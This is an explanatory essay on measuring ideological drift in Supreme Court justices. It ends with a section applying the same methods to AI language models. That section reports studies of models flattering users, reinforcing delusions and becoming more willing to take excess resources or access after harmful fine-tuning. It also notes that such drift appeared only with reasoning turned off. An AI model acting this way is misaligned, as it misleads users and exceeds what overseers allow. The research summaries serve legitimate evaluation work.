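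Protest cases are harder for the defenders. Black joined the majority in *Edwards v. South Carolina* (1963), which reversed the convictions of black students who had marched to the grounds of the state capitol. In *Adderley v. Florida* (1966), he wrote the opinion upholding the trespass convictions of students who had protested outside a jail. He distinguished the cases on the grounds that Florida had used a specific trespass law, while South Carolina had relied on a vague charge of breach of the peace, and that jails, unlike capitol grounds, are not usually open to the public. His colleagues' votes suggest that the difference was real. Of the eight justices who sat in both cases, Black and three others sided with the students in the first and with the state in the second, and it seems unlikely that all four turned against protesters in the same three years.

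Black had distinguished speech from conduct before he applied the distinction to civil-rights protests. He used it in 1949, writing for a unanimous Court in *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.*, which let Missouri stop a union from picketing an ice company to make it join an illegal boycott. But in 1942 he had dissented when the Court let Texas use its antitrust law against peaceful picketers at a restaurant. The two pickets had different aims, which may explain his votes. If they don't, he took a narrower view of the right to protest in the 1940s, well before the period that most of the debate covers.

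The line becomes hard to defend in two of Black's last cases. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hugo Black*, he gave absolute protection only to "pure speech", and so he dissented in *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), when the Court protected students who wore armbands to school. Wearing an armband is at least arguably conduct. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), however, a man had worn a jacket with a vulgar message against the draft, and Black joined a dissent that called this "mainly conduct and little speech", even though the offence lay entirely in the words. A reader who knew only Black's opinions of the 1950s would have expected him to vote the other way.

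Three weeks after *Cohen*, Black voted to let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers. In a passage that Broadus reproduces in *Hugo L. Black*, Black wrote that Madison and his allies had meant to outlaw exactly this kind of injunction. His position was as absolute as it had been in 1951. The evidence supports Black's claim on the press, political dissent and unwritten rights, but not on offensive or disruptive expression, where he seems to have stretched the idea of conduct to cover cases it did not fit.

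He also once admitted a change, which was to the left. In 1949 he had written that the Fourth Amendment does not itself require courts to exclude evidence from illegal searches. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), he wrote that on further thought he had concluded that the Fourth and Fifth Amendments together do require it.

### Scalia's tightening and Thomas's flat line

Antonin Scalia said that the Constitution's meaning was fixed when people adopted it, yet Epstein and colleagues found that he moved right quickly, significantly and lastingly. The model's starting value probably did not cause this shift, because it was almost the same as the estimate that assumes his position stayed fixed. But the shift made little difference to his likely votes. Epstein and colleagues checked three cases and predicted that he would have voted conservatively in two of them in any term. In the third, *Shafer v. South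 Carolina*, about what jurors must know before imposing a death sentence, they predicted a different vote in only three terms.

Scalia's reading of the right to confront witnesses stayed the same while his score rose. In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), the Court let a child testify against an alleged abuser over closed-circuit television. Scalia dissented with three liberals because the Sixth Amendment gives the accused a right to be "confronted with the witnesses against him". In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), he wrote the opinion that restored a strict version of that right. All nine justices agreed that Crawford's conviction could not stand, and the model excludes unanimous votes, so it counts Scalia's liberal vote in 1990 but not the one in 2004. Like Black's poll-tax votes, this pair makes a consistent justice appear to have moved right, though a few such pairs could not produce the whole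 trend.

Scalia's method did change in one respect, by his own account. In an essay published in 1989, he called himself a faint-hearted originalist who probably could not bring himself to uphold a law imposing flogging. In a 2013 interview, he repudiated that description. If he meant it, he had become more faithful to his stated principle, which would tend to make his votes on punishment more conservative. A score can therefore move because a judge is applying a fixed principle more strictly.

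Clarence Thomas is the opposite case. Epstein and colleagues judged his scores stable, and Greenhouse illustrates his constancy with two dissents. In *Hudson v. McMillian* (1992), he argued that the Eighth Amendment's framers had not meant it to protect prisoners from harsh treatment. In *Deck v. Missouri* (2005), the Court barred states from routinely shackling defendants in front of the jury deciding whether to sentence them to death. English common law had a very old rule against shackling defendants at trial, but this time Thomas argued that the tradition should not control the case, because modern restraints don't hurt as the old irons did.

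Both votes were conservative, so a score counts them the same way. Thomas's reasoning is less obviously consistent, since he let history decide the first case but not the second. He could answer that he was following the reason for the old rule, which he took to be the prevention of pain. That is a respectable originalist argument, but a critic would want to know whether he looks past a historical rule's words to its purpose as readily when the words favour the state.

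Thomas has also openly changed his mind in a case that did not divide left from right, so the change had little effect on his score. In his first term, in *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992), he voted to keep a precedent that prevented states from making most out-of-state mail-order companies collect sales tax. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), he voted to overrule it and wrote that he should have joined Byron White's opinion against it in 1992. The five-justice majority in *Wayfair* included Ruth Bader Ginsburg as well as Thomas, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch.

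### A test based on reasons

An analyst who wants to know whether a judge kept a principle can combine votes with opinions in three steps.

1. Find a legal question that the judge answered twice, and check how colleagues voted each time. If several of them switched together, as in *Edwards* and *Adderley*, the two cases probably asked different questions.
2. Apply the reasons in the earlier opinion to the facts of the later case. If they lead to the later vote, the judge has been consistent even if the votes point in opposite directions. If they lead to the other result, the judge has changed, even if both votes count as conservative.
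3. See whether the judge mentions the earlier opinion and explains the difference.

The last step matters because an admitted change can be consistent with a fixed principle. If a judge has always said that new facts or binding precedents should alter the result, changing it for those reasons follows the same principle. The strongest evidence against the judge's claim is an unexplained conflict with their own earlier reasoning. Sisk proposes a similar standard for a judge's conscience, which he thinks requires candour, an accurate account of inconvenient facts and honest engagement with contrary precedent. He used it to criticise Blackmun, but it applies equally to judges whose results he likes.

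The test is limited because judges choose which earlier opinions to discuss, and law clerks help write the explanations. A judge who admits a change gives good evidence of it, but not mentioning an earlier opinion is weaker evidence of concealment, since the judge may have seen no conflict.

### Robert Jackson on presidential power

Robert Jackson joined the Court in July 1941 after serving as Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General. The next summer, Roosevelt had a military commission try eight Nazi saboteurs who had landed in the country. In *Ex parte Quirin*, the Court unanimously allowed the trial and promised a full opinion later. According to Vladeck's *52. Justice Frankfurter's "Soliloquy" and the Nazi Saboteurs*, the commission convicted all eight men four days after the ruling, and the government executed six of them on August 8. When the justices returned in October to write their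 opinion, Jackson circulated a separate draft, which he never published.

The Court's opinion relied on Congress's approval of such commissions. Greenhouse reports that Jackson would have gone further. Jackson wrote that the saboteurs were the President's prisoners because the President heads the armed forces, and that their treatment was "an exclusively military responsibility".

Ten years later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Jackson agreed, and his concurring opinion became the most famous American opinion on the limits of presidential power. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and at its "lowest ebb" when the action conflicted with Congress's will. Greenhouse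 asks whether this could be the same man, and suggests that in 1942 he still saw government from the President's side, but later learned what unchecked executive power can do when he spent a year prosecuting Nazi leaders at Nuremberg.

Her explanation is plausible, but the two cases raised different questions. *Quirin* concerned the President's power over enemy agents in a declared war, while *Youngstown* concerned his power to take private property at home. Jackson drew that distinction himself in 1952, writing that he would give the President the widest latitude in commanding military force against the outside world. His 1942 draft opinion fits easily with that view.

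*Johnson v. Eisentrager* (1950) is a closer match for *Quirin*. Jackson wrote the Court's opinion (excerpted in Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism*), which denied German prisoners held abroad the right to challenge their detention in American courts. He had returned from Nuremberg four years earlier, so if the experience had turned him against executive power generally, he could have shown it here. Fisher finds that Jackson often said courts should not exercise their usual independence in wartime, which suggests continuity, but Fisher also thinks Jackson's principles were "not always clear or consistent".

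*Youngstown* and Jackson's work as Attorney General are a better pair for showing a change. In 1941 he had publicly defended Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft factory during a strike, and Truman's lawyers cited this in 1952. Jackson distinguished the two seizures on their facts. He also wrote that a judge cannot treat an advocate's self-serving statements as authority, even when the judge was the advocate. This candid explanation rests on his change of role from advocate to judge.

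Jackson was even more open about changing his mind in *McGrath v. Kristensen* (1950), when he joined a decision that contradicted a legal opinion he had given as Attorney General. He collected earlier judges' apologies for changing their minds and praised the practice of giving up old views for better considered ones. Thomas quoted him on this in *Wayfair*. Judging by these cases, Jackson became more willing to limit the President at home but changed little on enemy prisoners, and he usually admitted a change when he knew of one. His ideal points, which moved right over the same years, show none of this.

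### Measuring method from the text

Comparing pairs of opinions is slow, and a determined critic can always find a pair that looks inconsistent. Researchers have therefore tried to measure judges' methods across large numbers of opinions.

The simplest approach is to count signs of a method, such as dictionary citations by judges who say they follow a law's ordinary meaning. *Oasis or Mirage* (2013), by James Brudney and Lawrence Baum, found that dictionary use rose sharply in the Rehnquist and Roberts Courts as textualism spread. But justices who focused on a law's purpose cited dictionaries about as often as the textualists did, and the justices chose their dictionaries ad hoc. Counting citations would therefore be a poor test of whether an individual judge had kept to a textual method, especially since a judge can cite a dictionary after reaching the result on other grounds.

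Language models can classify a passage by its reasoning instead of its vocabulary. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), by Rosamond Thalken and colleagues, compared several models with legally trained readers, who labelled passages from Supreme Court opinions. The labels recorded whether the reasoning was formal, relying on rules and text, or broader, also considering consequences and purposes. General-purpose generative models did poorly when given the same written instructions as the readers. The team got the best results by taking a smaller model already trained on legal documents and training it further on the labelled passages. Its classifications broadly matched historians' accounts of how legal reasoning has changed.

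Generative models have improved greatly since then, so that ranking may no longer hold. The human readers also often disagreed, and better models would not fix that. A model cannot be more accurate than the labels researchers use to judge it. If two lawyers can't agree on whether a paragraph is formal, a small shift in a judge's share of formal paragraphs may come from the labelling.

An analyst using a current model for this should also guard against its prior knowledge. A model trained on decades of commentary on *Griswold* may label Black's dissent "textualist" because scholars do. Removing names, dates and case titles helps, though a famous passage may still be recognisable. Comparing the model's accuracy on famous and obscure opinions would show how serious the problem is. Even perfect labels would describe only how a judge justified decisions, so to test whether the judge kept the same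 principles, the analyst would have to connect those labels to the votes.

### Do principles decide votes at all?

Testing whether a judge has kept the same principles is useful only if those principles affect the judge's votes. Political scientists who hold the attitudinal model believe that justices vote for the outcomes they favour and find legal reasons afterwards. They argue that justices are unusually free to do this because they face no elections, seek no higher office, choose their own cases and have no court above them. The cases justices accept usually have good legal arguments on both sides, so a justice can nearly always find one that supports the preferred result.

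Felix Frankfurter's career is among the best evidence for this view. His admirers considered him a consistent advocate of judicial restraint, meaning deference to the other branches of government. A restrained judge should defer to those branches whether their actions are liberal or conservative. According to Epstein and colleagues, Harold Spaeth examined Frankfurter's record in 1964 and concluded that his restraint was "thoroughly subordinated" to conservative values. Once Spaeth took Frankfurter's politics into account, his professed principle was a weak predictor of his votes.

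A forecasting contest also seems to favour the attitudinal side. Ruger and three colleagues compared legal experts' predictions for the Court's 2002 term with those of a statistical model, all made before the cases were decided. The model used a separate decision tree for each justice and a few general facts about each case, such as the court it came from and the kinds of parties involved. It predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, against 59% for the experts, who could study the legal arguments. But the experts predicted individual justices' votes about as well as the model did, so knowledge of the law was of some use.

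Legalists, who think law explains much of how judges vote, have a good answer to evidence of this kind. Presidents choose judges partly for their legal philosophies, which differ in the results they tend to produce. A president who wants conservative results will look for someone who rejects unwritten rights, and that judge will then cast conservative votes in abortion cases out of sincere legal conviction. The votes will closely match the judge's politics, and an outsider will be able to predict them from either the judge's politics or the judge's legal philosophy. The legal and political explanations therefore both imply that votes will be highly predictable.

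For that reason, legalists put most weight on votes that go against a judge's politics. Sisk offers several from Scalia, including *Craig* and a 1987 dissent that would have let the family of a dead serviceman sue the government because no statute clearly prevented it. The most impressive is *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), in which Scalia cast one of the five votes to protect flag burning, and his vote decided the case. The text alone did not determine the result, since Black had applied his own literal reading to flag burning twenty years earlier and concluded that a state could punish it.

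An attitudinalist can reply that Sisk only presumes what Scalia wanted, and that a handful of examples from a career of nearly thirty years proves little. Sisk's examples also all come from Scalia's first four terms, before most of his rightward movement. Scalia cast another such vote later, in *Crawford*, but a few selected cases cannot show how common such votes were.

A fairer comparison would use every case in which a judge's stated method and presumed politics point in opposite directions. Lawyers who don't know the votes would pick out the cases and say what the method requires. Suppose they find 24 in a judge's first decade and 25 in the last, and the judge follows the method in 18 of the early cases but only 10 of the late ones. The drop from 75% to 40% is about 2.6 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. That would be direct evidence that the judge's commitment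 to the method had weakened, whichever way the judge's ideal point had moved.

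## Finding out why justices drift

An analyst can show that a judge has moved without knowing why. Ruger lists several possible reasons for Harry Blackmun's drift: a concern for "the little people", a taste for evidence, William Brennan's persuasion and annoyance at the nickname "Minnesota Twin". Any of these would fit his record, and one justice's career isn't enough to show which of them caused the drift. Researchers therefore look for causes that should produce a similar pattern across many justices.

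| Proposed cause | How it would work | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|
| New colleagues | Justices offset an appointment that shifts the Court, or a colleague persuades or provokes them | Movement soon after an appointment, largest among those far from the newcomer |
| Public opinion | Justices live through the same events as everyone else, or want to protect the Court's standing | Most justices moving the same way, soon after opinion does |
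| President and Congress | Justices avoid rulings that the elected branches would undo or ignore | Movement toward whoever holds power, mostly in cases about statutes, which Congress can rewrite |
| Journalists and social circles | Justices want the respect of people they read and meet | Movement among newcomers to Washington, toward the views of its elite |
| The work itself | Years of similar cases expose a flaw in a doctrine | Late movement, often in one subject |

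### New colleagues

Smirnov and Smith (2011), in *Drift, Draft, or Drag*, studied the 26 years between 1938 and 1994 in which the Court's membership changed. For each year, they calculated how far the Court's average Martin-Quinn score would have moved if the continuing justices had kept their previous scores, and compared this with the actual change. In 14 of the years, the continuing justices moved against the calculated shift. In four they moved with it, in seven they barely responded, and one case was unclear.

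Smirnov and Smith say that the continuing justices offset about 49% of the shift in those 14 years. But they divided the offset in those years by the average shift in all 26 years. The figures in their table for the 14 years alone give an offset of about 42%, which is still a lot.

The direction of movement raises a bigger doubt. From 1971 to 1994, the continuing justices moved left in all nine years with a new appointment. Two of those appointments, in 1986 and 1993, shifted the Court left by these scores, so justices who were trying to offset them should have moved right. A general leftward trend explains all nine years. The offsetting theory does better on size, since the leftward movement averaged 0.19 in 1975, 1990 and 1991, when much more conservative justices replaced three liberals, and 0.07 in the other six years. (The shift in 1971 was nearly as large as in 1990, though, and drew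 almost no response.)

Bolder conservative claims from lawyers could also explain the trend. Smirnov and Smith think they needn't worry much about the docket because the scores place justices relative to one another. But relative scores do little to rule out this explanation, because their study's outcome is the Court's average position, not how far each justice moved from the others.

Their most striking statistic largely follows from how they defined extremism. They found that justices became more extreme when an appointment moved the Court's average away from them, and that this shift accounted for 66% of the variation in extremism. But they defined extremism as distance from the Court's average, so if the average moves from 0 to 0.3, a justice at −1 becomes 0.3 more extreme without moving. If no justice moved, the coefficient in their regression would be about −1. They got −1.188, so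 only the excess is evidence of movement. When they used the size of the shift alone to predict changes in the justices' own positions, it accounted for only 5% to 8% of the variation.

Explanations of a single justice's drift are no easier to test. Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in 1992 that Thurgood Marshall's stories "would, by and by, perhaps change the way I see the world". According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Report*, others link her move toward the centre to Antonin Scalia's disparagement of her opinions. Either influence would have moved her left, so the direction of her drift can't show which one mattered.

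Departures and promotions may also contribute to drift. John Paul Stevens moved left fastest between 1989 and 1994, and Ruger suggests that after Brennan and Marshall retired, Stevens began to voice positions they had expressed. William Rehnquist moved toward the centre after he became Chief Justice in 1986. A Chief Justice chooses who writes the Court's opinion only when he votes with the majority, so one who often dissents gives up much of his power.

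### The public and the elected branches

O'Connor joined the 1986 decision that let states punish gay sex, and in 2003 voted to strike down a Texas law that did so. She said the two votes were consistent because they rested on different constitutional provisions. In *Becoming Justice Stevens*, Dorf (2010) thinks the better explanation is that her views had changed along with society's. But he points out that societies often change because younger people replace older ones, without many individuals changing their minds. Justices serve into old age, so we should expect them to lag behind the public.

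*Ideological Drift Within the United States Supreme Court* cites earlier research showing that justices respond to public opinion after a delay of about one term. This delay is hard to check with smoothed scores, and if a change in public opinion moved all nine justices equally, it could not be detected from their votes. Public opinion also doesn't fully explain drift, because David Souter moved left while Scalia moved right during the same years on the same Court.

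The theory that justices drift to accommodate the elected branches has a similar problem. Blackmun and Stevens were moving left while Republicans held the White House from 1981 to 1993, which counts against simple deference to presidents. But Democrats controlled the House throughout and the Senate for about half that time, so it isn't obvious which way an accommodating justice would have moved. *Partisanship “All the Way Down” on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Epstein 2023) offers more recent evidence against accommodation, reporting that the justices' votes show increasing antipathy toward presidents of the other party.

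### Journalists and the move to Washington

Critics on the right use the term "Greenhouse effect" for the idea that conservative justices move left to win praise from the press. The term refers to Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*. The law professor Adrian Vermeule, quoted by Power Line, objects that conservative justices kept defecting, perhaps more often, even as the mainstream media lost influence.

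Lawrence Baum's *Judges and Their Audiences* (2006) makes a broader argument, that judges care about the regard of colleagues, lawyers and social peers as well as the public. Greenhouse reports that Baum analyzed civil liberties votes by Republican appointees since Earl Warren and found that those from outside Washington were more likely to become liberal. Whether they had lived there before joining the Court made more difference to how their voting changed than their initial ideology did. Greenhouse adds that Blackmun and O'Connor both made a disruptive midlife move to a city they hardly knew, which left them open to new influences.

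Baum and Neal Devins later extended the argument in *The Company They Keep* (2019). They said that justices respond to the elites they belong to, and that a conservative legal elite now gives Republican appointees an approving audience of their own. If they are right, Washington society should have less influence on recent appointees, and the older evidence may not predict how these justices will behave.

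### Learning from the cases

Some justices may drift because of what they see on the job. Lewis Powell, Blackmun and Stevens all came to reject the death penalty, and Dorf reports that each cited years of death-penalty cases as a reason, though Powell said so only after he retired. Experience could just as well move a justice to the right. For example, a justice might see affirmative action at work for twenty years and turn against it.

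Dorf therefore adds a second explanation, that constitutional law itself leans liberal. Judges have to apply broad principles such as equal protection even-handedly, and once they accept a principle, they tend to extend it to new claimants. He calls this idea unproved. It also leaves much unexplained, including why Hugo Black, Felix Frankfurter and Byron White moved right.

### What a president could know beforehand

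A nominee's reputation for moderation does little to predict later drift. Ruger compared Segal-Cover scores with later movement in Martin-Quinn scores for 25 justices who served at least ten years and found no significant correlation. The plot showed neither the arch he would have expected if moderates moved most nor the U shape he would have expected if they moved least. With 25 justices, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, so he could have missed a moderate one.

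Dorf on Law's *Why Do Some Republican Supreme Court Justices "Evolve" While Others Don't?* (2007) summarises a different predictor that Dorf had proposed earlier, substantial experience in the federal executive branch. Republican presidents had appointed twelve justices since 1969, and six of them had such experience: Burger, Rehnquist, Scalia, Thomas, Roberts and Alito. Dorf judged all six more conservative than any of the other six, though he conceded that Burger might be an exception.

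That comparison is about how conservative the justices were, not how far they moved. Epstein and colleagues judged the movement of ten of the twelve, and their findings support Dorf less clearly. All six justices without executive experience moved left, but so did Rehnquist, who had it. The three who did not move left (Burger, Scalia and Thomas) all had executive experience. If experience made no difference, the chance of all three falling in that group of four would be 1 in 30. But a researcher could try many traits, and with ten unrelated ones, the chance that at least one would fit this well is 29%.

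Dorf thinks Republican presidents used government service to tell committed conservatives from moderates. He doesn't claim that service itself prevents drift. *Executive Branch Socialization and Deference on the U.S. Supreme Court* argues that service also shapes judges. In executive-power cases from 1942 to 2007, justices who had worked in the executive branch supported it more often. Such deference is narrower than ideology, and a justice could defer to presidents for thirty years without drifting left or right.

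Executive experience and Washington residence are also nearly the same variable, since most of the justices with the first had the second. Samuel Alito is a partial exception, because he worked in the Justice Department but came to the Court from New Jersey. His score rose from 1.422 in the 2005 term to 2.473 in the 2021 term, which fits Dorf's predictor better than Baum's, but one justice isn't enough to decide between them.

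Owens and Wedeking (2012), in *Predicting drift on politically insulated institutions*, analyzed more than 1,000 speeches, articles and separate opinions from before the justices' nominations. They used software that infers a style of thinking from word choice. Justices whose style was inconsistent from text to text later drifted more. The result concerns how far a justice moves and not in which direction, so a president could not use it to predict whether a nominee would drift to the left. A nominee who had given campaign speeches and written tax opinions might also look inconsistent only because the two call for different language.

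### Do Federalist Society justices move right?

The Federalist Society is a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers that began in 1982. Lynch argues in *The Conservative Ideological Drift of Federalist Society-Associated Justices* that the society protects its members from leftward drift and pushes them right, because like-minded people tend to make one another more extreme.

Lynch used the scores of all 15 Republican-nominated justices who sat between the 1982 and 2021 terms, seven of whom had links to the Society. For each justice in each term, he subtracted the first-term score from the current one and divided by years served, so Alito's average drift by 2021 was 1.051 ÷ 16 = 0.066 a year. His regression controlled for the justice's first score, religion, service as Chief Justice, the term and the number of linked colleagues. Linked justices' drift was 0.129 points a year further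 right than that of otherwise similar justices, with a standard error of 0.023. Predicted drift was about +0.05 a year for linked justices and −0.07 for the others.

A gap of 0.12 a year would reach 1.8 points in fifteen years, so the effect is large if it is real. But the 241 observations come from only 15 people, and successive values for one justice share the same starting score and most of the same path. Lynch clustered his standard errors by justice, the usual remedy, but clustering tends to understate the error with so few justices. Scalia and Thomas account for more than half of the linked justices' terms, and the estimate for Chief Justices depends on two men, Rehnquist and Roberts. Some of Thomas's apparent rightward movement may come from the model's low starting value for him.

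Selection is a serious rival explanation. No Republican appointee before Scalia in 1986 had a link to the Society, and every one after Souter in 1990 did. Linked and unlinked appointments overlap only from 1986 to 1990, when Scalia, Anthony Kennedy and Souter joined the Court. Over roughly the same period, presidents became more careful about whom they chose. *Making the Supreme Court* (2021) describes how Republican and Democratic justices went from a mix of ideologies in the mid-twentieth century to a clear split along party lines. Controlling for the term in which a justice voted doesn't separate the two explanations, because it doesn't account for how the president chose her.

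Choosing firm conservatives would explain why linked justices didn't move left. It explains a move to the right less easily, which is a point in Lynch's favour. But his own test of group influence on the Court found no evidence of it (the coefficient for the number of linked colleagues was −0.002, with a standard error of 0.007). The influence could still come from the network outside the Court, but his data don't measure how much contact each justice had with it.

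Amy Coney Barrett will be a useful test case. She has links to the Society, but she came from Indiana and had never served in the executive branch. Lynch's account predicts that she will move right, while Baum's and Dorf's predictors suggest she will move left. The federal appeals courts could provide a better test, since only about 30% of their judges are active members of the Society. A researcher could compare members and non-members whom the same president appointed to the same court, and follow both groups for twenty years.

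### Coinciding trends and uncertain scores

A justice's steady drift will correlate with anything else that changes steadily, including crime, public tolerance and the number of conservative colleagues. Comparing changes from one term to the next is safer than comparing levels, but the smoothing in Martin-Quinn scores makes neighbouring changes similar, so an analyst who treats them as independent will be too confident in the results.

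The scores are also estimates, and an ordinary regression treats them as exact. Suppose a justice's scores each have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the errors in two distant terms are unrelated, her average drift over sixteen years has a standard error of about 0.02 a year. Over a single year, even with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it is 0.25, or five times the rightward drift that Lynch predicts. To carry this uncertainty into a regression, an analyst can use the random draws behind the scores:

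1. Run the Martin-Quinn model and save, say, 100 widely spaced draws. Each must contain every justice's whole path, because errors in different terms are related. The public files give only summaries, so the analyst has to run the software.
2. Calculate every justice's drift separately in each draw, and fit the same regression 100 times.
3. Average the 100 coefficients to get the estimate.
4. Combine the two sources of error with the formula below.

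total variance = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

W is the average squared standard error from the regressions, B is the variance of the coefficient across draws, and M is the number of draws. Suppose the average coefficient is 0.12, W is 0.0009, B is 0.0016 and M is 100. Ignoring B gives a standard error of 0.03, so the coefficient is four times its standard error. Including B gives a standard error of √(0.0009 + 1.01 × 0.0016) = 0.05, and the ratio falls to 2.4.

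This method can also understate a real effect. The Martin-Quinn model assumes that every justice is equally likely to step left or right, so its draws pull linked and unlinked justices toward the same pattern. A single model can avoid this by estimating the positions and the effect together:

θ this term = θ last term + γ × link + step

Here link is 1 for justices with ties to the Society and 0 for others, and γ is the extra movement per term. The analyst would add the other predictors in the same way, along with a separate tendency for each justice, so that thirty terms of Thomas don't count as thirty independent tests of the Society's influence. The uncertainty in γ would then reflect both the uncertainty in the scores and the small number of justices. The estimate would still not show whether the Society changed its members or presidents chose members who were already likely to move right.

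## Tracking changes of values in AI systems

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also leaves a long record of answers, many of them on moral and political questions. Its expressed values are the positions those answers imply, just as a justice's revealed position is the one their votes imply. If the answers shift over a year, the system may have changed, or people may be asking it different things. Analysts of justices face the same problem, but analysts of an AI system can sometimes put the same question to the old and new versions on the same day.

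### How a released system changes

A company can replace a model without changing its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. Later studies have found similarly abrupt changes in behaviour more closely related to values.

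*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) examined how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Each conversation began with one of 14 prompts, and another model played the user for 20 turns. A fixed version of GPT-5 graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In mid-August 2025, the GPT-5 model that OpenAI provides for testing ChatGPT's behaviour showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. In early October, the model with the same name showed more helpful behaviour than harmful. The August results came from an earlier benchmarking project, so small differences in procedure could have mattered. But GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which suggests that the reversal came from a change in the GPT-5 model rather than in the test.

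That model's name ended in "latest", so OpenAI was free to update it. Even a model with a dated name, which should stay fixed, may sometimes change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs of a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper infers a silent update because the procedure and model name were the same in both months. Eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the test software, so this one case is weak evidence.

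Openly announced updates can matter as much. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared three generations of four openly available model lines on five fixed tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points between neighbouring generations, compared with about 2.2 from chance alone, and nearly half the changes were declines. Other behaviour can stay stable across updates. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) cites a study in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 responded largely consistently to tests of 18 managerial decision biases.

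Further training by a customer can also change a model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. He then asked them questions unrelated to medicine, including whether they would take more resources or access than a task needed. Llama 3.1 8B's share of acceptable answers to these questions was 31 percentage points lower after training on entirely harmful advice than after training on correct advice alone.

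The other model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, its share of acceptable answers fell by 1 point with reasoning on and by 30 points with reasoning off. A customer who tested the model only with reasoning on, the usual setting, would have missed the change. Kaplan caused these changes deliberately, in small models and mostly with one training run for each share of harmful advice, so the results show that further training can cause such changes but not how often it does.

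Long interactions can change a model's answers without changing the model itself. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models a set of questions, giving them a task, and then asking the questions again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. GPT-5's change after reading probably wasn't due to chance variation, because only 1.7% of its answers to such questions changed when it did web research instead.

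Gentler conversations seem to have smaller effects. *PoliticsBench* (2026) took eight models through four stages of political role-play, and none moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departures from a user's original instructions levelled off during a conversation, and that reminders reduced them. The direction can also reverse, as in *Model vs. User* (2026), where some models expressed a value strongly in their first reply and more mildly later.

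A change within one conversation counts as drift only if it carries over to later ones, as it can when the system stores memories and reuses them. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests models on 2,400 series of conversations, each spread over several sessions. Models that adapted heavily to the user resisted drift poorly, while those that kept closer to the facts missed legitimate changes in the user's beliefs.

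### Item response models for AI systems

Researchers have begun to place language models on the same kind of ideological scale as justices. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, told models to pretend to be Supreme Court justices and gave them 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026. They combined the answers of 40 models with the votes of 16 justices and fitted a one-dimensional item response model with MCMCpack, the package that also runs the Martin-Quinn model. Every AI model they plotted was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy.

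Their statistical model is static, so it gives each justice and each AI version a single position, and they call these estimates snapshots. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) also applies item response models to political ideology and checks whether some questions work differently for different families of language models. No published study appears to have used a dynamic item response model to track values across successive versions of one AI system.

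Such a study would still need questions that stay the same. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) explains that when test questions are easy, the estimated difficulties can account for all of the easiness, leaving the group's estimated ability where the prior puts it. A shift shared by the whole Court creates the same problem.

The data that Aldahoul and colleagues collected could also help researchers study judges, although they do not draw this inference themselves. An archived AI version keeps the same position, so its answers to cases from both 2006 and 2026 could link the two periods. The Court itself never provides such a fixed participant. The analyst would have to check that the version was not recalling the Court's decisions and that later commentary had not shaped its answers to old cases.

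### A procedure for measuring change

Kaplan describes a practical procedure for checking whether further training has changed a model. The steps below extend it to successive versions of one system, with notes on which parts of each step come from AI research and which are inferred from the evidence on judges.

1. State the commitment before looking at any answers. Say what the system should do, in which kinds of case, and what would justify a different answer. Kaplan decides beforehand which answers count as acceptable. Listing legitimate reasons for change is an inference from judges such as Roberts, who switched sides on abortion clinics to follow a precedent.
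2. Keep a set of anchor items, the same questions on every occasion. Kaplan recommends questions that the model neither always passes nor always fails. Research on justices supports this, because a vote says most about a justice who is near the cut point.
3. Run the archived versions again alongside the new one, with the same settings. Kaplan also runs the unmodified model twice, to see how much two sets of answers differ when nothing has changed. If the model can reason before answering, he tests it with reasoning on and off.
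4. Estimate the change and its uncertainty separately for each kind of question. In a trial run, Kaplan found no clear change in the average over seven kinds of behaviour (−2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4), although one of them had fallen by about 18 points. A justice's overall score can hide opposite movements in the same way.
5. Compare the reasons as well as the choices. The idea of applying the old version's stated reasons to the new version's case is an inference from the paired-question test for judges. The analyst should not assume that the written reasons caused the answer, for a model any more than for a justice.

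The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Kaplan asked each of his 30 questions about self-interest in six different wordings. Because answers to the same question tend to agree, he treated the 180 results as 30 independent observations. With 30 questions, he could detect changes of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave acceptable answers, and of 6 to 11 points in less consistent models. An analyst who finds no change should report how large a change the test could have missed.

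Anchor items can also introduce errors. Suppose a court ruling changes the best answer to one question, but the system and the other questions stay the same. If the analyst uses that question as the only anchor, both the system and the other questions will seem to have changed. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) warns that a badly chosen anchor can hide a change in some questions and create an apparent change in others.

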